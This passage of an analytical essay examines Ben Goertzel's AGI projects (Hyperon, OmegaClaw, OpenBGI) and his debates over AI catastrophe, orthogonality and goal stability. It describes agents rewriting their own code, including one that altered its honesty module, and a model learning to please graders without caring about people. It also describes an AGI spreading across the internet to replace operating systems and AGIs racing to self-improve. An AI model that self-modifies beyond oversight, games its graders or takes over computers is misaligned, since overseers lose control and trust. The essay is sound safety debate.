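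The mathematics of 2026 is much stronger evidence against him. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao discussed an example, found with Anthropic's model Fable, that refutes a long-standing conjecture in algebra. Tao noted that brute force would be unlikely to find it. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Muehlhauser had used in 2012 as an example of a machine's goal.

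If understanding a subject means being able to solve new and difficult problems in it, AI now understands a good deal of mathematics. Goertzel may have meant something else by understanding. He said in 2020 that people learn language by using it with others and connecting it to what they see, and a proof does not show that a model has learned this way. But he also predicted what this kind of system would be able to do, and that prediction was far too pessimistic.

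His remark about size is harder to judge, because companies did not rely on size alone. They also trained their models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and gave them tools. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, Goertzel pointed to a leak of about 600,000 lines of code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He described the code as a mass of tricks, many of them symbolic, that the language model needed around it. He also said that in mathematics, a proof checker supplies the contact with reality that a language model lacks. OpenAI did publish its Unique Games proof in a form that a checker can verify, but a checker only catches mistakes, and the model still had to find the proof.

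By 2026 Goertzel thought language models could be "a quite valuable component of an AGI system", though not its centre. He described them as a "knowledge oracle" that the system's main loop could query. The transformer had played a similar role in his grammar experiment, so he had changed his mind more about how much knowledge language models contain than about their role in an AGI system.

Goertzel told Shapira that language models have poor memories, little grounding in reality and little creativity, and that they recombine what people have fed them "in a shallow way". Moshkovitz's later comment on the Unique Games proof is hard to reconcile with that view. Goertzel also objected that companies freeze a model's weights, the numbers set during training, before anyone uses it. A brain keeps learning while it works, but companies freeze the weights because further training tends to overwrite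 what a network has learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

A test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gives Goertzel's point about memory some support. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, which he leads, cites the model's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system explores unfamiliar environments and must work out the goal. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 99.9 per cent on one that kept its reasoning between requests. Keeping that reasoning clearly helped a great deal, but this required only an adapter, and OpenAI did not have to rebuild the model around a shared graph.

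Goertzel's forecast about the companies also looks poor in hindsight. At 2:19:19 he said that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was about a thousand times more likely than OpenAI to build AGI. He admired DeepMind for hiring people with many different approaches, and saw OpenAI as devoted almost entirely to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and reward. DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg had also once worked for him at Webmind.

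In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that Astra qualifies as AGI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also declared that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society objected that neither man had given a definition or a test. OpenAI built AGI first if Brockman is right; otherwise Google may still do so, since its Gemini models are among the strongest available. But odds of a thousand to one against OpenAI now look far too long, even for an offhand remark.

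### From OpenCog to OpenBGI

The rewritten OpenCog is called Hyperon, and Goertzel and colleagues described it in *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023). It keeps the Atomspace and adds a programming language, MeTTa, whose programs can inspect and change themselves while they run. In 2026 Goertzel told Shapira that his team had spent three years making the system work at a large scale, and that it "now basically works". They were still moving two decades of earlier prototypes onto it.

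In 2024 SingularityNET joined two other blockchain projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, in the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance, and they began merging their cryptocurrencies into a single token. Ocean made tools for sharing data, and Goertzel was already working to connect it to SingularityNET in 2020. Ocean left the alliance in October 2025. A shared token can bring in money and users, but its price reflects traders' expectations and is a poor measure of the AI's quality.

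The alliance later released Hyperon Alpha 1, together with a trial version of its own blockchain, ASI:Chain, for developers. The chain is partly a response to the trouble Goertzel had with blockchains in 2020, and its programs are written in MeTTa. In the ASI Alliance's announcement, he invited developers to combine neural networks with logic and evolutionary learning, and acknowledged that there was "still work to be done". Robotics and Automation News and SecurityBrief Asia covered the launch with the same quotation from him. Their reports confirm the release but are not independent tests of the software.

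Goertzel was most excited about OmegaClaw. It began as his answer to OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model carry out tasks on a computer. He considered OpenClaw's code a mess. Patrick Hammer, a SingularityNET researcher, wrote a version in MeTTa. The Fetch.ai guide *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw* puts OmegaClaw's main loop at about 200 lines. The loop receives a message, chooses a skill and acts. OmegaClaw has a working memory, a long-term memory and the Atomspace, where, Goertzel said, it keeps a record of what it did and why.

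Goertzel told Shapira that OmegaClaw had, "at least subjectively", far more ability than he thought he had put into it, and that benchmarks might not show this. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, he recounted how the first OmegaClaw agent, Max Botnick, found a mistake in the mathematics of its own honesty module and reprogrammed itself. Other agents broke themselves while trying to improve.

These impressions come from the man who proposed the system. OmegaClaw also relies on ordinary language models for much of what it does, so a striking conversation may come more from the model than from the Atomspace. A fair test would give the same language model the same tasks with and without Goertzel's additions. Goertzel's *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* describes a plan to start with a group of OmegaClaw agents, measure their performance on a set of tests, and then improve them step by step.

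Goertzel was also working on the problem of frozen weights. Developers normally train neural networks by backpropagation, which sends errors back through the whole network to calculate how each weight should change. In predictive coding, each layer tries to predict the activity of a neighbouring layer and adjusts its own weights when the prediction is wrong. Goertzel hoped this would let a language model learn during a conversation. He said that academics had studied the method for years but nobody had scaled it up, and that his team had written a framework called FabricPC to do so.

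All this needed more computing power and more people than SingularityNET had. Goertzel therefore started OpenBGI, short for Open Beneficial General Intelligence, which paired a company with a nonprofit. He said OpenAI should have been set up this way, and he wanted agreements that would stop the company from squashing the nonprofit once AGI arrived. He appealed for researchers, experienced managers and "aligned capital" in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*.

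Goertzel did not expect to raise as much as OpenAI or Anthropic. He hoped to make up the difference with volunteer developers, as Linux had, and with processing power borrowed from people's phones and laptops. These devices could help run AI, but training a large model is much harder to spread across them, because the processors have to exchange results constantly and home internet connections are far slower than the cables inside a data centre.

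### Openness through downloadable models

Open AI did spread widely after 2020, but mostly because companies published the weights of models they had trained. Anyone with suitable hardware can download such a model, run it privately and train it further. At the end of 2026 the best of these models are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026) reports that Ergo, an American model, passed 65 per cent of tasks on Amazon's own coding test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 per cent, though Ergo cost a tenth as much. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead on two coding tests.

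These models have also spread much as Goertzel wanted free AI to spread, by becoming common before governments could respond. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees complained that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, had adopted Chinese models, and warned that removing them later would take years (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, November 2026).

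Once a company releases a model's weights, it cannot take back the copies. This gives users some of the independence that Goertzel hoped for from SingularityNET, without a blockchain. But that one company still chose the training data, decided how the model should behave and paid for the computing, and it can keep its next model to itself. Users can retrain their copy, but they can't learn from the weights alone how to build a better model from scratch, and few could afford to build one.

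SingularityNET is open in a different way. Nobody controls who joins the network or offers a service, but owners can keep their programs secret. Someone could put a downloaded Chinese model in a container and offer it there, but the model would still behave as its maker had trained it to. Goertzel thought an early AGI's character would depend on the work it did as it developed, so in his view the company that trained the model would still have a lot of influence over it.

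## The argument over catastrophe since the episode

By September 2025 the episode had 546,099 views and 13,173 likes on YouTube, but nobody seems to have written a sustained reply to what Goertzel said in it about catastrophe. His critics have mostly responded to his wider position.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a critique of the hype around AGI, describes Goertzel as "a vocal cyberlibertarian" who distrusts both the state and corporate monopolies, and contrasts him with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who are more alarmed and favour central control. The contrast fits their old quarrel over who should do the research, but "cyberlibertarian" fits Goertzel less well. He told Shapira that the right-wing libertarians on futurist mailing lists annoyed him in the 1990s, when he was "sort of an anarcho-socialist".

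### The reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die, and they call for an international halt. Goertzel answered on October 1 in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*. He granted that nobody can be certain AGI won't cause extinction, but called the leap from that uncertainty to "everybody dies" a "tremendous failure of imagination". He had made the same complaint in 2010 and 2015.

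Yudkowsky and Soares answer this kind of objection with an example from chess. A beginner can't predict the moves of a strong chess program, but can safely predict that it will win. They think we can likewise predict how a conflict with a superintelligence would end without knowing how it would unfold. But programmers build a chess program to beat its opponent, and Goertzel doubts that an AGI would be an opponent.

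He accused Yudkowsky of treating intelligence as pure mathematical optimization, separate from the bodies, experiences and relationships that shape real minds. He expected a mind that can improve itself to become more nuanced and better at relating to others. Such a mind could in theory combine a deep understanding of the universe with a stubborn devotion to one terrible goal, but he saw "no rational reason to assume it's likely". The book's argument does not depend on that combination, because a mind can be very nuanced about things that have nothing to do with us. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to end up with a complicated mix of strange wants, few of which would be best satisfied by a world of healthy, free people.

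Goertzel also repeated his objection to arguments about random minds. He wrote that people will build "mind children" that start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers today grow their systems rather than craft them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves well, and nobody directly chooses the goals it ends up with. They compare this to evolution, which shaped people to seek energy-rich food but produced a species that invents calorie-free sweeteners. This is a better argument than the one about random minds, because it applies even to builders who know exactly what values they want.

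One reader commented under the essay that Goertzel had misdescribed the book, which calls beneficial AGI impossible with anything like current technology, not impossible in general. That could have given Goertzel some common ground with the book, since he thinks current systems lack the right structure for moral agency and is building Hyperon for that reason. But it would be hard to exempt OmegaClaw from the book's claim, because it relies on ordinary language models.

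The essay's main evidence that intelligence and kindness go together comes from animals. Mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and generally show more warmth, and people extend compassion more widely than most other mammals do. But mammals also raise helpless young, which may explain much of the warmth. Octopuses are clever, but they usually live alone and sometimes eat other octopuses. Goertzel added that developers can influence the values of language models through training. This is hopeful, as he said, but it hardly counts against orthogonality, because if different training can give the same model kinder or crueller values, its intelligence does not determine those values.

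Goertzel thought the book's message was dangerous because fear might drive AGI research underground or give a small elite control of it. He also worried that AI would destroy jobs faster than poor countries could support the unemployed, leading to terrorism and fascist crackdowns while the first AGIs were still developing. Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt that binds everyone, so that no elite could continue the research, but Goertzel considered a halt "next to impossible by this point".

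### What Goertzel conceded to Shapira

In the 2026 debate, Shapira asked whether a superintelligence could kill everybody, leaving aside whether it would. Goertzel said "Sure," and added that it would not take a superintelligence, because buggy code connected to American weapons systems might be enough.

Goertzel expected human-level AGI in about 2029, the date that the futurist Ray Kurzweil forecast in 2005, though it might come in 2027 or slip to 2032. Kurzweil put the singularity, when machines far surpass humanity, in 2045. Goertzel thought an AGI would become significantly superhuman within six to twelve months, because it could make its own software ten or a hundred times as efficient before it got new chips. He said this would take months rather than a week only if the AGI were careful about altering itself. So Goertzel now expects a takeoff slower than Bostrom's fastest version, which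 takes hours or days, but still fast enough to worry people who fear one.

Shapira then asked Goertzel for his probability of doom. Goertzel answered "π percent," or about one chance in 32, because π is "a very nice number". His point was that nobody has a rational way to calculate this probability. But he said an estimate below 0.01 per cent seemed too optimistic about geopolitics, since nuclear weapons and engineered diseases could destroy humanity without AGI.

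Goertzel said he didn't need a figure for the risk because it would not change what he did. But whether to hurry depends on how the danger from AGI compares with the danger of going without it. Suppose AGI built now has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, ten more years of work would cut this to 5 per cent, and a safe AGI would end the other threats. If those threats carry a 0.2 per cent risk of extinction each year, waiting lowers the total risk to about 7 per cent. If they carry a 1 per cent risk each year, waiting raises it to about 14 per cent. These figures are invented, but anyone who recommends speed is making a judgment like this. The figures leave out the people who would die of disease during the wait, who matter a great deal to Goertzel.

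Shapira also separated three claims that people often run together, and Goertzel gave a different answer to each.

1. *A brilliant but cruel mind is possible.* Goertzel thought this was probably true.
2. *Such minds are common among the minds that could exist.* He was not as sure.
3. *People will build one.* He said this was the claim "we should actually care about".

Goertzel still called the orthogonality thesis "very dishonest and misleading", for much the same reasons as in 2012. But in a larger concession, he said he had tried and failed to convince himself, "even though I'm an optimist", that an AGI that "starts out an asshole" would probably become compassionate as it grew. In 2012 he had told Muehlhauser that a superintelligence would lose an idiotic goal. If it would not also lose its cruelty, nearly everything depends on the values an AGI starts with.

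Shapira thought AIs would get steadily better at bringing about the outcomes they want, and that one agent's success can be another's failure because everyone shares one world. Goertzel found this "a very childish and irrelevant way to look at the universe". He said he could beat his five-year-old daughter and her friends at all their playground games, but that this hardly sums up his life. An AI could still harm people without caring about competing with them, just as adults with no interest in playground games sometimes replace a playground with a car park.

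### Raising a machine well

Goertzel did not find it hard to say how to give an AGI good values. He said raising a child to be warm and compassionate is "not that hard", and that his three adult children were pretty nice people. Shapira objected that it is difficult to tell how much of a child's compassion is innate. Goertzel agreed that the capacity for compassion is innate and said a loving upbringing brings it out. An AGI's designers would therefore have to build in an equivalent capacity by putting motivation at the core of the system, letting it model itself and others, and making compassion one of its highest goals. Then they could raise it by doing useful work alongside it.

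This answers part of Shapira's objection, but the comparison with children is then no longer evidence that the task is easy, because children already have the capacity for compassion when parents begin raising them. Goertzel's designers would have to invent that capacity, and he gave no example of a machine that has it.

His case for teaching AI through upbringing rather than rules is stronger. On the Future of Life Institute's 2025 podcast *Facing Superintelligence (with Ben Goertzel)*, he recalled Jack Williamson's novel *The Humanoids*, in which robots ordered to protect people from harm don't let them use power tools, and drug them when they are unhappy. He said such orders fail because human values are complex, as Yudkowsky had always maintained. Goertzel thought principles work with children only when they sum up what the children have already learned by doing things with their parents.

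Goertzel had long planned to apply this to a baby-like AI that people would raise in virtual reality or in a robot body, according to the notes to London Futurists' *Creating Benevolent Decentralized AGI*. OmegaClaw instead uses a language model that has already learned from a large part of the internet. A company has also trained it to behave in certain ways, so his team starts after much of the model's training is done.

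If a company rewards a model during that earlier training for answers that a grader marks highly, the model might learn to please the grader without coming to care about people. This worry is about language models, not the rest of Goertzel's design, but OmegaClaw could inherit the habit from the model it uses.

### The mathematics of keeping goals stable

A compassionate AGI would still have to stay compassionate while it rewrites itself. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers describe mathematically how an AI affects the world, state exactly what counts as safe, and have a verifier prove that the AI meets that standard. Goertzel replied in May 2024 with a post titled *Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept*.

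Goertzel gave his practical objections in the Future of Life Institute interview. His own design for a language model that better resists one kind of attack would run at about half speed and would still not be provably safe. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, slows a program several hundredfold. A country that accepted such slowdowns would soon change its mind if its rivals did not accept them. He hoped the first AGI would find more efficient methods and persuade the world to adopt them. He described a science-fiction possibility he couldn't rule out, in which an AGI spreads across the internet and replaces everyone's operating system with a secure one. This requires people to trust the first AGI before anyone has shown it to be safe, and it would be very undemocratic for one program to take over every computer.

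Goertzel did look for a weaker mathematical result. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (December 2024), he gives an AGI a metagoal, a goal about its own goals. Write G(t) for its goals at time t, and d for some measure of how different two sets of goals are. The metagoal asks that

d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t−N)), with c less than 1.

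Each change must therefore be smaller than the one before by at least a fixed factor, c. If c is ½ and the first change has size 1, the next is under ½, the one after that is under ¼, and the goals move at most 2 units in total.

Goertzel then appeals to the Contraction Mapping Theorem. If a rule brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed factor each time, repeating it leads to the same point from any start. For example, if you keep halving a number and adding 1, you approach 2 wherever you start. Goertzel argues that a self-modifying AGI with this metagoal would on average settle into a stable pattern in the same way. He calls the argument semi-formal and lists seven ways it could fail, including that the metagoal might be too weak or that the AGI might modify itself in ways that slowly bypass it.

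A more basic gap in the argument is that the metagoal shrinks the changes within one system, while the theorem requires two different systems to move closer together. A kind AGI and a cruel one could each make smaller and smaller changes to its goals without becoming more alike. If they did converge, as the theorem requires, they would end up with the same goals, and at least one would have lost the goals it started with.

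Goertzel accepts that random events would also keep nudging the goals, and expects the changes to settle at a small but steady size. But the metagoal compares each change only with the previous one, and nothing ties the goals to where they began. A hundred changes of one unit each would typically carry them about ten units away if the directions were random, and a hundred units if they all went the same way. Goertzel's other version, "moderated goal evolution", explicitly allows such drift, since it limits the size of each change without requiring the changes to shrink. He also suggests that an AGI that sees no way to survive or grow under either metagoal might turn to "more adventurous self-modification", which is when people would most want its values to hold.

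By the time he spoke to Shapira, Goertzel had done more of this work and described one result as "reasonably rigorous": an AGI that is already compassionate, has the right design and is intelligent enough will probably remain compassionate, because it could simulate the effects of a change to its own code before making it. A system near human level can't do this well, and he had no such proof for that stage. He considers the period between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence the most dangerous, so the result applies only after the worst of the danger has passed. Shapira worried that an early version might settle on something horrible. Goertzel answered that the main obstacle to a proof is that nobody has a workable mathematical description of the human world.

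In the meantime he relies on experiments. OmegaClaw agents sometimes misread what a user wants and do "the wrong dumb thing", and some have disabled themselves by rewriting their own code. Goertzel's team now has each agent test changes on a clone of itself first. This will catch a change that makes the agent crash, but it could miss one that makes the agent's values worse, because the clone might still run well. When he spoke to Shapira, the team had not yet added the sophisticated goal system that is supposed to make OmegaClaw beneficial, so the failures are little evidence of whether that system will work. Goertzel would have preferred to solve the problem by theory, and admitted that trial and error was "not satisfying to me intellectually".

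### Many superintelligences, and the hurry to build them

Shapira couldn't see how a world of many separately owned superintelligences would stay in balance. Goertzel expects them to form a "mindplex", a word Yudkowsky invented for him to describe something between a single mind and a society. Its members could exchange parts of their minds directly, instead of relying on speech and email as people do. He argued that cooperation would win because agents who share ideas freely can solve more hard problems than agents who compete and hide things.

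But this is a reason for the AIs to cooperate with each other. People can't swap parts of their minds and would have little to offer in return, so they would depend on the AIs caring about them. Shapira asked whether combining selfish AIs would help much, and Goertzel said only that he expected a caring mindplex "if we do it right". He later conceded that there could be "a malevolent mindplex also". In his 2024 paper, Goertzel had dismissed having several AIs watch over one another because it guarantees nothing unless they have the right motives. An open network therefore can't make up for giving the AIs the wrong values.

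He was more worried about the years before the mindplex, when people would use early AGIs for their own ends. He would rather have many groups in every country doing this than Trump, Xi and Putin each controlling a large AGI, and he regarded a wise world government as science fiction. In the Future of Life Institute interview he described how an arms race could continue among the AGIs, with each hurrying to improve itself to protect the people who made it. He hoped an open network would become so much smarter than its rivals that they gave up. But he also said that such a network would not vote to go slowly if it believed a centralized rival was going fast and wanted to jail its developers, which implies that the open network would join the race.

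Shapira offered Goertzel an imaginary dial that would double the speed of everyone's AI research. Goertzel said he would turn it up. "I think I can get there before these guys anyway," he said. Doubling everyone's speed would not change who finishes first, so a lead makes turning up the dial seem harmless but is not a reason to do it. Goertzel has other reasons, such as curing disease and preventing wars. But if he is wrong about his lead, turning up the dial would bring forward the day when a company he distrusts builds the first AGI. He was short of computing power and staff at the time, and his largest competitors had far more of both.

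### Both fears inside the companies

In 2020 Goertzel treated corporate control as a greater danger than rogue AI. In September 2026 people inside the companies began to warn about both at once. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic, saying that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". Coxon sees the companies' conduct as a large part of what makes the technology so dangerous. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then said he personally put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Later, about 1,337 employees of the major Western AI companies asked the US government to help them pace AI progress, according to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

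Others still worry more about what people do with AI than about AI itself, much as Goertzel did. Franzen is less worried about extinction than about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) calls claims of an imminent AGI apocalypse spurious and treats AI companies' reckless expansion as the bigger threat.

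Days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading companies to slow how fast they improve their models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly signed on, while the White House pushed back. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, Goertzel (2026) called the appeal "dubious" and Yudkowsky's thesis "extremely incorrect". Yet in 2025 he had said that going from AGI to superintelligence at full speed would probably be irresponsible. Unlike Amodei, who wants to slow down now, Goertzel would do so only once human-level AGI exists. By his own account, that is when the danger will be greatest and the competitors will have the least reason to trust one another.
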